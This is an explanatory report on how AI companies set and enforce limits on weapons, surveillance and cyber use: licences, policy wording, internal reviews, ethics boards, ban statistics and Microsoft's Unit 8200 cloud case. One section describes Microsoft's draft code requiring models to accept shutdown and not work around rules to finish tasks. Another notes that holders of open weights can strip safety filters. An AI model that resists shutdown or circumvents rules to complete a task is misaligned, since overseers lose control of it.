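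More than 3,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face used the licence of Meta's Llama 2, according to Klyman. Such adoption figures are weak evidence of control, because a developer that copies a standard licence gets its list of restrictions without having decided how to enforce them. Other developers, including Microsoft with Phi-2 and xAI with Grok-1, released models under ordinary open-source licences that allow any use.

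A security contractor could download a model whose licence forbids surveillance and use it to build a tracking tool. The developer would probably never find out, but if it did, it could declare the licence terminated and sue.

A claim for breach of contract is more obvious, but it may not achieve much. The developer has to show that the contractor accepted the terms, and a company that gave its model away will find it hard to prove that it lost money. A copyright claim would be more useful, since a court can order an infringer to stop. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that someone who breaks the conditions of a free software licence can infringe copyright. But it is unclear whether copyright protects a model's weights, because an automated process produces them and American law protects only what humans create.

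The developer has even less legal recourse if the contractor gives a copy to a police force. According to a legal critique of the RAIL licences cited by Klyman, the contractor has no duty to enforce the restrictions against the police, and the developer can't sue the police directly. Even a developer that wins in court can't recall the copies on other people's machines.

The licences probably still have some effect. Klyman expects most private companies to comply, because their lawyers don't want the risk, and most users don't want to do what the licences forbid. But weapons and surveillance clauses are least likely to deter the people they are meant for.

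Neumann and Jones propose a technical substitute in which separate, smaller models screen what goes into and comes out of the main one. Users would have to keep these filters up to date, or the main model would stop working. They wouldn't have to send private data to the developer. But someone with the weights and the skill to run them can probably also remove the check.

### How the wording works now

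New policies from Anthropic and OpenAI took effect in November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* contains more detailed prohibitions, while OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) rely more on short, general phrases.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Bans designing, testing or operating weapons, including software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement" | Bans "weapons development, procurement, or use" |
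| Surveillance | Bans tracking people without their consent, including by face recognition or predictive policing | Bans real-time biometric identification in public and building face databases without consent |
| Cyberattack | Bans breaking into systems "without authorization of the system owner" | Bans "malicious or abusive cyber activity" |
| Biological risk | Bans making biological weapons and altering agents to "adjust or optimize" their lethality or spread | Bans biological weapons as one of several kinds of weapon |
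| Who can get an exception | Certain government customers; vetted security and life science researchers can get looser safeguards | Specific partners, case by case |

A few words can change what a policy prohibits. Under Anthropic's cyber rules, whether an attack counts as a legitimate test or a crime tool depends on whether the system's owner agreed to it. The biological clause has no such qualifier. Read literally, it covers a vaccine researcher who weakens a virus, since making a virus less lethal also "adjusts" its lethality. Anthropic's verification programme for life scientists changes the technical safeguards, but the policy doesn't say that it also changes the rule.

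OpenAI prohibits predicting whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling". A police force that combines a profile with one informant's tip could argue that it is outside the ban.

The exceptions for governments matter even more. Anthropic may sign contracts that "tailor use restrictions" to an agency's mission and legal powers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. For example, the December 2025 version of its support page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* let selected agencies use the models to analyse foreign intelligence but still banned uses for weapons, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations. Anthropic's criteria included how much independent and democratic oversight an agency had, which is sensible, but Anthropic alone applies them.

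OpenAI prohibits national security and police work unless it gives approval, which customers can seek. Its *Principles for National Security Partnerships* explain what it might approve. OpenAI rules out mass domestic surveillance, but defines this partly as "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection and monitoring. OpenAI may therefore accept surveillance that a statute authorises and loosely constrains. The definition also covers only people within a government's own jurisdiction, so it does not protect foreigners abroad.

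The limit on weapons is similarly flexible. OpenAI won't support systems that select and attack targets without "appropriate" human authorisation. People must decide in advance on matters such as the type of target, the area and the time limit, but they don't have to approve every strike. Uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed", and neither are offensive military operations. Read alone, the usage policy's ban on weapons gives a very different impression.

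The other four companies' texts leave different gaps:

- Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, in its December 2024 version, bans tracking people without their consent and helping to spread malware, but has no separate clause on weapons. It forbids using biometrics without "legally required" consent, so this rule is weaker wherever the law doesn't require any. Google may also make exceptions if the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. (Its separate pledge not to build AI for weapons, which it removed in 2025, was a rule for Google itself.)
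- Meta's policy for Llama 4, from 2025, has the broadest military ban, covering "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". It also bars malware and biological weapons. Users may infer sensitive facts about people if they have obtained the right to do so under applicable law.
- Microsoft's code of conduct for customers of its AI services restricts the persistent tracking of people without valid consent, in addition to the ban on face recognition by American police.
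- xAI's 2025 policy was much shorter. It told users to obey the law and not to harm people, and singled out weapons of mass destruction.

All six companies prohibit helping someone make a biological weapon, at least through a general ban on illegal activity. These rules lose them almost no revenue, because no lawful customer wants to pay for that help. The policies differ on conventional weapons and surveillance, where governments will pay a lot, and they contain the most exceptions on those subjects.

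When OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement in early 2026, it faulted other labs for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. But outsiders can seldom check a contract's terms, and The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI offered no proof that its agreement contained the limits the company had described.

### OpenAI removes its military ban

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's policy prohibited uses with a high risk of physical harm and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. OpenAI then removed the reference to the military but kept a ban on developing or using weapons. Its changelog says the revision was meant to make the policies "clearer" and more specific to each service, and doesn't mention the military. The change became widely known only because *The Intercept* reported it two days after the revision.

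Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice president, then explained more fully at Davos that many people thought the blanket ban ruled out work that OpenAI considered worthwhile, such as preventing suicide among veterans. Later that year OpenAI cited its work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on helping defenders protect critical networks.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, had already objected in *The Intercept*'s report that, with only a weapons clause left, OpenAI could support military operations as long as the work didn't directly involve developing weapons.

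OpenAI could have kept its general military ban and made exceptions for cyber defence and care for veterans, so its reason doesn't explain why it had to remove the ban. Suchman's reading also fits later events better. By late 2026 OpenAI was willing to consider work on targeting, which goes beyond the operational support she had described. It has also narrowed its weapons ban since dropping the general one.

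Companies often call such changes "clarifications." Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) also describes most of its revisions as clarifying existing rules, although it does discuss the election rules under a separate heading. Comparing the old and new texts shows what changed more reliably than the company's summary does.

### Meta opens Llama to American national security agencies

Meta kept the military ban in Llama's licence but announced in November 2024 that American defence and national security agencies could use the models, as could contractors including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. It made similar exceptions for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in 2025 it added more allies in Europe and Asia.

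Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that the United States and its allies would be safer and richer if American open models became the world standard, because China was investing heavily to overtake them. He gave mundane examples, such as helping aircraft technicians search maintenance documents.

Three days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had built a military tool on an older Llama model. Meta said this broke its policy, but the company had no practical way to stop the researchers. The ban had mainly kept out law-abiding customers, including the American government. That strengthens Meta's case for the exception, but the Chinese use of Llama weakens the claim that releasing American models openly gives democracies an advantage.

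Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the AI industry's power, and her colleagues had warned in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that commercial models were a poor basis for military systems, since adversaries could extract personal data from them or exploit their flaws. They wanted militaries to keep their systems separate from commercial models. Clegg's examples don't resolve this concern, because the exception covered far more than maintenance manuals.

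Meta narrowed its limit but still applies the ban to most of the world. A reader of the licence would not know about the change, nor would a researcher who coded its clauses as Klyman did.

### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. Despite the similar name, it covers what Microsoft's own models may do, whereas an acceptable use policy tells customers what they may do. Klyman calls a document like the draft code a "model behavior policy", which a developer carries out by training the model or filtering its output.

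*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, a September 2026 report in THE Journal, an education technology magazine, describes the code's main rules. Human control ranks above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail at a task rather than work around the rules to complete it.

Microsoft has to build these rules into the model, so a customer can't breach them by signing a false declaration, as it can with a usage policy. Testers can check some of the rules directly, for instance by ordering a model to stop halfway through a job. But keeping a model under its operators' control doesn't determine what they may use it for, and hospitals and surveillance agencies both want models that obey them.

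The code was still a draft, and Microsoft was not yet using it to train models. The company planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

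## Company reports, surveys and interviews on internal review

A written policy only affects a product or a sale if someone checks the company's plans against it before the company goes ahead. Microsoft has published an unusual amount about how it does these checks, but nearly all of the evidence comes from Microsoft itself, and it covers the steps of a review much better than the results.

### How Microsoft reviews a risky product

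In its 2025 submission to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, Microsoft divided risky uses of AI into three groups. Restricted uses carry specific limits, usually on developing or deploying the system. Sensitive uses could seriously affect people's opportunities, safety or rights, so employees must report them for review. Unsupported uses are ones that Microsoft can foresee but didn't design or test the system for, or that it advises customers to avoid.

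Some restricted uses are banned outright. Before the European Union's first prohibitions on AI took effect in February 2025, Microsoft created restricted uses to match them, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*. It added screening questions to the software in which engineers document their systems, and wrote guidance to stop sales staff from marketing general-purpose products for the banned purposes. These restrictions cost Microsoft little, because European law already ruled out those sales.

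Reviewers have to exercise judgment about sensitive uses. A system needs a review if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Because misuse counts, a product team can't avoid a review by saying that customers aren't supposed to use the product that way.

Microsoft's *Governing AI*, from May 2023, and an undated training page, Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, describe roughly these steps:

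1. An employee, who may be an engineer or a salesperson, reports the case through a central tool. Teams also have to check their existing systems against the definitions at least once a year, under Microsoft's 2022 internal standard.
2. A "champion" from the employee's part of the company works with the Office of Responsible AI to gather the facts and see whether an earlier case already provides an answer.
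3. Reviewers study the team's written impact assessment, question the team and consult specialists.
4. If the case is new or the stakes are especially high, it goes to a panel that includes engineers, lawyers, human rights specialists and people who deal with customers.
5. The reviewers issue requirements that the project must meet before it can go forward.

The training page seems to describe an older version of the process, in which an internal committee called Aether heard the difficult cases and advised Microsoft's senior leaders. Those leaders made the final decision on cases that were both novel and high-impact. Reviewers could therefore hold up an ordinary project, but senior leaders decided the cases most likely to involve a large customer or a new market.

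Most of the reviews that Microsoft describes ended with conditions on the product. After several reviews of Custom Neural Voice, which produces a synthetic voice almost identical to a real person's, Microsoft required customers to apply for access and state what they wanted the voice for. It also added checks that the speaker had agreed and was taking part. Reviewers of a tool that drafts summaries for radiologists required a doctor to sign off each draft before it entered a patient's record. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, declines to evaluate individual employees' performance.

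These conditions are real constraints, but they also made the products easier to sell. A hospital would probably not buy a radiology tool that filed reports on its own. It is harder to find cases in which Microsoft lost a customer because of a review.

### A police request with three parts

In one such case on the training page, a law enforcement agency wanted face recognition for three purposes: checking drivers' identities at traffic stops, speeding up admission to prisons, and verifying prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. An employee reported all three, and the reviewers treated each one separately.

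Microsoft refused to support the traffic stops because street cameras have to cope with bad light and awkward angles, the software made more mistakes with women and minorities, and a mistake could lead to a wrongful arrest. It allowed a trial in prison, where conditions are easier to control. Microsoft required human control over the system and training for the staff who used it, and the agency had to go back to Microsoft before using it for anything else.

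*Governing AI* describes a similar refusal. A California police department wanted real-time face recognition on body cameras and dashboard cameras, and Microsoft concluded that this was premature and turned down the deal. This may well be the same case. If so, the two accounts differ on who ended it. According to the training page, the customer decided not to pursue the idea after Microsoft explained the problems.

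Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, mentioned another refusal at a Stanford conference in 2019. Microsoft had declined to put face recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that the democracy monitor Freedom House rated "not free". He didn't say what the contract was worth or name the country, so outsiders can't check what happened there next.

Microsoft's account of the California case, published as Adobe's *The building blocks of Microsoft's responsible AI program* (2021), calls the result a new "redline". But "premature" is a weaker reason than "redline" suggests, because it leaves room to approve the same request once the software is accurate enough or a law permits it.

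### What the case numbers leave out

Microsoft has released case totals for different periods, some of which overlap. The 2023 figure comes from the first edition of its *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, and the latest figures come from the 2026 edition.

| Period | Sensitive-use cases |
|---|---|
| July 2019 to May 2023 | More than 600 |
| 2023 | 300 |
| 2024 | 396 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | More than 450 |
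| All cases from 2019 to June 2026 | More than 1,900 |

The totals show that employees use the system increasingly often. Much of the growth came from generative AI, which accounted for 77% of cases in 2024. Microsoft told the OECD that it doesn't regard rising case numbers as a sign of success.

Microsoft doesn't report how many of the 1,900 cases ended in refusal. Two or three refusals are known, but the true number could be much higher. Even a full count would be hard to interpret. If salespeople know that reviewers will reject a certain kind of deal, they stop proposing it, so a strict system can record as few refusals as one that approves everything.

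Microsoft could publish more informative figures, such as how many projects teams withdrew during review, how often executives overruled the reviewers, and how much revenue the refusals cost. It could also say who the customers were. Nearly 30% of the cases in the latest year, or roughly 130, were custom projects for particular customers. Microsoft reports that about 21% of these were in health care and life sciences and 10% in financial services, but gives no share for police, military or intelligence customers. Cases involving those customers matter most for red lines, as Microsoft's later inquiry into the Israeli military's use of its cloud illustrates.

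The workload is also growing. Besides the sensitive uses, experts across Microsoft advised on more than 1,300 generative AI products and features in 2024 and nearly 2,500 in the year to June 2026. To cope, the company now has employees answer a few factual questions, and software then assigns the requirements. This probably catches more products than a manual process would, but it depends on accurate answers from people who want to launch their products. Microsoft says it has added quality checks for this reason.

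### When a launch gets ahead of the review

In 2022 Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed that small tests had included results from an early version of the model and that the board hadn't reviewed them beforehand, although the board approved the work later.

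In the other episode, the technology newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off its entire ethics and society team, which helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products. The team had about 30 members in 2020 and seven after a reorganisation in 2022. In a recording from that reorganisation, a Microsoft vice president told the team that top executives were putting very strong pressure on staff to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly.

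Microsoft kept the Office of Responsible AI, which runs the formal reviews, and has since expanded its wider programme. By early 2025 it counted more than 540 employees in its responsible AI community, over half of them full-time. The layoffs show that executives can remove people who work alongside product teams without changing the published policy, but they don't show that Microsoft gave up on review.

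### How often boards discuss AI

Surveys of directors give some idea of how many boards pay attention to AI, though they contain little about individual decisions. Deloitte, a consulting firm that sells advice on AI governance, surveyed 695 board members and executives in 56 countries for the 2025 edition of its *Governance of AI*. Thirty-one percent said AI was not on their board's agenda, down from 45% in the previous edition. Two-thirds said their board had little or no knowledge or experience of AI.

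In a 2025 survey by the National Association of Corporate Directors, an American membership body that trains directors, about 62% of public company boards set aside time for the full board to discuss AI, but only 27% had written AI oversight into a committee's charter. Putting AI on the agenda is easy, so giving a committee formal responsibility for it is a better sign that someone will ask for reports when nothing has gone wrong.

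Fewer surveys cover whether a board has approved an AI policy. A 2025 poll of about 3,000 professionals by ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security staff, came fairly close. Twenty-eight percent said their organisation had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 15% a year earlier. Respondents could say yes even if the board hadn't approved the policy, and many such policies only tell employees what they may type into a chatbot.

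These samples consist mostly of companies that buy AI. A bank's board may discuss AI at every meeting without ever considering whether to refuse a customer. The respondents also chose to take part, and directors who care about the subject are probably more likely to answer, so the true level of attention may be lower than the surveys suggest.

### What the reviewers say

Researchers have interviewed staff who work on responsible AI. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) talked to "ethics owners", their term for people in Silicon Valley whose job was to turn a company's principles into practice. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed about 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*.

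Many of these people had responsibility without much authority. One ethics owner told Metcalf and colleagues that if employees saw a review process as a roadblock that added no value, they would ignore it, because nothing forced them to follow it. The ethics owners therefore had to persuade others in the company that their work was useful, often by presenting it as a way to avoid bad publicity or make a better product. That approach works well for problems such as a speech system that misunderstands some customers, but badly for a profitable product that performs exactly as the buyer wants.

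Rakova and colleagues found that companies mostly acted after outside pressure, such as a critical news story or the prospect of regulation. Responsible AI work often belonged to no particular role, so nobody's job depended on it. Practitioners said an ideal company would build reviews into ordinary product development, and some wanted people at several levels to be able to stop a system before launch.

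Deadlines were a particular problem for the people Ali and colleagues interviewed. Their companies organised work around launches, so raising an ethical concern shortly before one threatened a date that many colleagues' plans relied on. Some interviewees tried to get involved earlier, but that took personal relationships with product teams, and frequent reorganisations broke up those relationships. The layoffs at Microsoft fit this account.

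Incentives also worked against them. Product teams had numerical goals for users, revenue or speed, but there was no comparable figure for harms prevented. An engineer could be promoted for shipping a feature but was unlikely to be promoted for persuading the company not to build it. Ali and colleagues concluded that individuals took on the risk of raising concerns personally, especially if they came from marginalised groups and had already found it harder to be heard.

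Ordinary engineers had similar difficulties. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about Power*, surveyed 115 people who build software and interviewed 21. Participants' concerns ranged from small defects to the military purpose of a whole product. Whether they felt able to object depended partly on money and immigration status, since a worker whose visa is tied to a job can lose the right to stay in the country if they lose that job. Microsoft has recently revised its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI. This might help, though a policy against retaliation can't protect someone from a reorganisation.

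These studies can't show how common the problems are. The samples are small, the participants volunteered, and people with a grievance may have been keener to talk. Confidentiality agreements may also have kept some people who left over a dispute from taking part. Several of the researchers worked for technology companies, which probably helped them find participants but may have influenced what they heard. Most of the interviews took place before the rush to sell generative AI, so deadline pressure may have got worse since. But the studies reached similar conclusions at different companies, so they are unlikely to have found only a few unhappy teams.

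### Google's nine-day council

An outside board could in principle avoid some of these problems, because its members don't depend on the company for their careers. On 26 March 2019 Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to consider difficult issues such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. The council was due to meet four times that year.

Objections began almost at once. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Some critics also objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew. On 4 April Google dissolved the council, saying it could not work as intended in the current environment.

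The council had no power to block a product, and it never met, so its end isn't evidence of whether Google would have taken its advice. It failed because Google chose the members without getting its own staff to accept them. Google wanted a range of political views, which is reasonable for a body advising on technology that everyone uses, but employees saw the choice of James as an endorsement. A council that had an agreed purpose and rules for choosing members from the start might have lasted longer.

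### Axon takes its board's advice, then rejects it

Axon, which makes Taser weapons and body cameras, set up an ethics board in 2018 with outside experts on policing, civil liberties and technology. The board lasted four years and dealt with real products. As in most such arrangements, its role was advisory.

In 2019 the board advised against face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell face-matching products for them "at this time". The decision was unusual and Axon deserved the credit it got. But Axon gave up little by making it. The company had no such product on sale, the technology worked badly on moving cameras, and several American cities were considering bans, so the limit was still untested.

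The Taser drone was different because Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, was personally committed to it. The board spent more than a year discussing a drone that could fire a Taser, and in spring 2022 it voted eight to four against even a small trial with police. A few weeks later, on 24 May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas.

On 2 June Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to stop attackers in schools. The plan went much further than the police trial the board had just rejected, and the board had not had a chance to study it properly. Members had pleaded with Axon to hold back. They published their disagreement the same day, warning among other things about surveillance of schoolchildren and the spread of armed drones. Smith argued that the country needed new ideas after so many shootings and that the announcement would start a public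 debate.

Axon paused the project three days later. Nine board members, a large majority, still resigned on 6 June. They wrote that many of them felt the company was trading on the tragedy. They had also lost confidence that Axon would consult them before its next announcement.

Axon later relied on a different outside group, its Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. The limit on face recognition lasted until the Edmonton trial of December 2025, in which up to 50 officers wore cameras that compared faces with the police watch list. The officers received no alerts, and trained staff examined the matches afterwards. Axon's chief executive described the trial as early field research and said testing outside the United States would help the company decide what to do at home. Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle still affected accuracy, and that the effect could be greater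 for people with darker skin.

Barry Friedman, a law professor who had served on the old board, told the Associated Press that police should not use such technology without clear evidence of its benefits. Axon could reply that it had only ever promised to wait, and that a trial is how to gather evidence. That reply is fair on accuracy, but it doesn't address the old board's other concern, that communities should have a say before their police adopt the technology. Edmonton's police sent their privacy assessment to Alberta's privacy commissioner on the day they announced the trial, which left no time for an outside review before the trial began. Axon has narrowed its limit, and will have dropped it if the trial leads to a product on general sale.

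### Where reviewers got their power

Neither Google's council nor Axon's board had a veto. Microsoft's reviewers have something close to one in routine cases, since a project has to meet their requirements before it goes forward. A product team that dislikes a condition therefore has to convince someone senior to remove it, and may decide that complying is quicker, whereas Axon's board members had to convince the chief executive to stop. The India tests suggest that even when approval is required, engineers may start what they regard as a small experiment without asking for it.

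Early review helped in the cases that went well. Microsoft's team for Copilot for Security, a tool for analysts who respond to cyberattacks, submitted it for review early in development, when the design was still easy to change. Axon's board reached its view on face recognition before the company had a product to cancel. However, early reviewers tend to get their way partly because less money is at stake, so their success is weak evidence that they could stop a product customers had already ordered.

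Independence from sales matters for a similar reason. Microsoft's champions hear about problems early, but they share managers and deadlines with the engineering and sales teams whose projects they help check. The Office of Responsible AI is separate from those teams and can be stricter. Axon's outside experts had no sales targets, but they advised a company whose chief executive wanted the drone, and its directors did not have to hear their objections before the announcement. A right to take a disagreement to the directors might have delayed the announcement by a few days, long enough for the mood after the Uvalde shooting to settle.

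Eight members of Axon's board voted against the project in private, with no effect, but their public statement and the criticism that followed got it paused in three days. Microsoft's reviewers have no comparable outlet, because the company decides which of their cases to make public. The Axon members' strongest threat was to resign publicly, which they could do only once. When Axon returned to face recognition three years later, the people who had argued against it were commenting as outsiders.

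## Records of enforcement after the sale

Axon's board and Microsoft's reviewers mostly judged products and deals in advance. After a sale, the company has to find out what its customers do, and it can watch some of them closely and others hardly at all. AI developers ban millions of accounts a year, but these figures show little about how much misuse the developers miss. In the best-documented action against a large customer, Microsoft acted against an Israeli intelligence unit on evidence from a newspaper.

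### How a provider catches a forbidden use

Enforcement starts when a customer signs up. A consumer usually gives an email address or phone number, and perhaps a payment card. A business may have to prove that it exists and describe what it is building, and the provider can check the answers against sanctions lists and the list of countries it serves. The provider learns who the customer is, but mostly has to trust what the customer says about the purpose.

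A company can give different customers different levels of access. Most people get a model that refuses to write working attack code, for example, while a security firm that has passed extra checks gets looser filters. This keeps honest specialists as customers without offering everyone the same help. It also means mistakes in vetting specialists matter more than mistakes in vetting other customers.

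Next, automated classifiers, usually smaller models trained to recognise forbidden requests and answers, scan the traffic. When violations are rare, most of their flags can be wrong. Suppose one in 10,000 conversations breaks a rule, and a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In ten million conversations, it will flag 900 real violations and about 100,000 innocent conversations, so fewer than one flag in a hundred will be right. Banning every flagged user would remove many innocent customers, so providers combine several signals or ask people to review the flagged conversations.

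Detection is easiest when the forbidden material is already known. Software can compare uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. This matching produced about 84% of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic sent to the American clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026. No comparable method exists for surveillance, because a request to transcribe a phone call looks much the same whether it comes from a call centre or a spy agency.

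Human investigators handle the more complicated cases. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company's team reviews what an actor did, tries to work out who is responsible, bans the accounts and uses the findings to improve its defences. Leads come from Anthropic's own tools and enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. OpenAI's investigation of a Cambodian group that ran romance and investment scams began with a tip from another company, WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

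The provider can warn a user, or restrict, suspend or close the account. A banned user can usually appeal. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that the user logs in to the banned account and fills in a form, and staff look at the case again.

These procedures suit individuals and small businesses, whose accounts a provider can close with almost no harm to itself. Cutting off a defence ministry involves lawyers and senior executives, and the ministry may have a contract, pay the provider a lot of money and have political allies.

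### What the companies report

Anthropic publishes a running total of its bans. The July edition of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the figure in the January edition. The earlier numbers come from the 2025 edition and a predecessor, *Platform Security* (2025).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
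|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic doesn't break the total down by reason. It bans people for breaking its usage policy, breaking other terms of service, or opening an account in a country it doesn't serve. The total may therefore include people in unsupported countries who only wanted help with homework, as well as people who wanted help with a weapon. The latest jump could reflect more users, a campaign against accounts opened in bulk, or stricter rules. The higher success rate of appeals suggests that Anthropic also made more mistakes or became more willing to admit them.

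Anthropic also publishes case studies. Its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They included surveillance, conventional weapons work, biological misuse and "illicit distillation", which means training a rival model on Claude's answers without permission. Only one, a distillation case, involved the company's Fable or Mythos-class models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). This may be because those models had better safeguards, because fewer people had used them, or because their misusers were harder to catch.

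OpenAI's threat reports describe individual cases without giving overall totals. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). A network can contain any number of accounts, so this figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's. Google's threat researchers publish similar case studies about its Gemini models.

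OpenAI's June 2026 report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China, where OpenAI doesn't offer its service. Members of one group posed as Americans and complained online that data centres were raising electricity bills. Someone in the other asked ChatGPT for a system to monitor people's social media posts, and it gave general advice about storing data but no ideas for collecting it. It also refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident. OpenAI banned both groups and found that most of their posts attracted little or no attention.

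The case shows two kinds of enforcement, since the model refused some requests immediately and investigators closed the accounts later. By then, the operators had published much of what they had asked for. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers two more influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, that used invented journalists and a think tank.

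These companies choose which cases to publish, and they have a reason to prefer cases in which a foreign adversary misbehaved, the safeguards worked and little harm followed. None of the OpenAI cases above involved a large paying customer.

### Why bans don't measure misuse

The number of correct bans is the number of accounts that break the rules multiplied by the share of them the provider catches, but outsiders see only the result. If a service with 100 million accounts bans one million of them, it may have two million violators and catch half, or 20 million and catch 5%. The share of accounts breaking the rules would be 2% in the first case and 20% in the second.

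A rise in bans is just as ambiguous. Misuse may have increased or detection may have improved, which would have opposite implications for how well the limits are working. One person with 500 accounts can also add 500 bans to the total.

Appeals don't measure how many people a provider bans by mistake, either. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, or 0.4% of the total, but only about 3.5% of banned users appealed. If users who didn't appeal had been wrongly banned as often as those who did, there would have been 1.2 million mistakes. The true number is probably well below that, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal.

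A provider could estimate both missing numbers by checking accounts at random. Suppose its reviewers examine 100,000 accounts and find 500 that broke the rules, 100 of which its ordinary system had already caught. Then about 0.5% of accounts break the rules, and the system catches about a fifth of them. YouTube has used sampling for years to estimate what share of views go to videos that violate its policies.

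But sampling requires someone to read the private conversations of people who aren't suspected of anything. It also works poorly for the most serious offences, because a random sample of 100,000 accounts will almost certainly contain nobody who is trying to make a pathogen.

Even a perfect estimate would cover only one company's service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different AI models at different stages of their work. Each provider may then see only requests that look harmless.

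### What a provider can see

How much a provider can detect depends mainly on where its product runs.

| Where the product runs | What the provider can usually see | What it can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | The account, its conversations and patterns across many accounts | Warn or ban the user |
| Programming interface | Requests from a business customer, unless the contract limits storage or review; seldom who the end user is | Block requests or cut off the business |
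| Customer's private cloud | Bills, volumes and which services are active; usually not the content | Disable services |
| Isolated government network | What the customer chooses to report | Withhold updates and support, or end the contract |
| Downloaded open-weight model | Nothing | Sue, if it ever finds out |

A programming interface lets other companies build a provider's model into their own products. A travel agency's chatbot, for example, may send the provider requests from 50,000 travellers through a single account. If one traveller asks for something forbidden, the provider can block the answer, but it needs the agency's help to identify the person, and cutting off the agency would punish the other travellers too.

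In a private cloud, the customer rents computing power and controls the data on it. Providers often promise not to look at that data, and many customers wouldn't sign without that promise. If the customer rents one company's model through another company's cloud, the model's developer may know less about how the model is used than the cloud company does.

Filters can still run inside an isolated government network that has no connection to the internet, but any alerts go to the customer rather than the developer. Anthropic has this problem with the American military's use of Claude. With an open-weight model, the user can also remove the filters. OpenAI's June report mentions that China's covert online operations emphasise locally run Chinese open-weight models, which no American company can monitor or switch off.

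The millions of bans therefore almost certainly come from consumer apps and programming interfaces. Many red lines concern police forces, armies and intelligence agencies, but these customers tend to use the arrangements in which the provider sees least of how its AI is used.

### Unit 8200 moves its recordings to Microsoft's cloud

In November 2021 Yossi Sariel, then the commander of Israel's Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, an August 2025 investigation with *The Guardian* and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that Nadella had supported a plan to give the unit a separate, customised area within Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Microsoft replied that Nadella attended for only ten minutes and that the unit was interested in how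 Azure protected data.

Before this, the unit could store the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects. On Azure it could store the calls of millions who were not suspects, and people in the unit spoke of "a million calls an hour". By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to some 200 million hours of audio, though some of it may have belonged to other units. Intelligence officers said they had used the calls to plan airstrikes in Gaza and to find grounds for arresting people in the West Bank. Several also said the system had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

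How much Microsoft knew is in dispute. Its engineers worked with the unit daily, and some had served in it. One intelligence source said that the company's local executives weren't supposed to be told exactly what the data was, but "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Microsoft said it had never known that anyone was using its services to monitor civilians or collect their calls.

### The first review finds nothing

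According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*, the Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military was using Azure to compile information from mass surveillance, and that several Azure subscriptions belonged to Unit 8200. In its first investigation, Microsoft interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and hired an outside firm. It announced in May that it had found no evidence of harm to people in Gaza or of any breach of its terms.

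Microsoft admitted that the review could not cover the ministry's own machines or the government cloud that other companies run for Israel. But the recordings were on Microsoft's servers, so neither gap explains why the review missed them.
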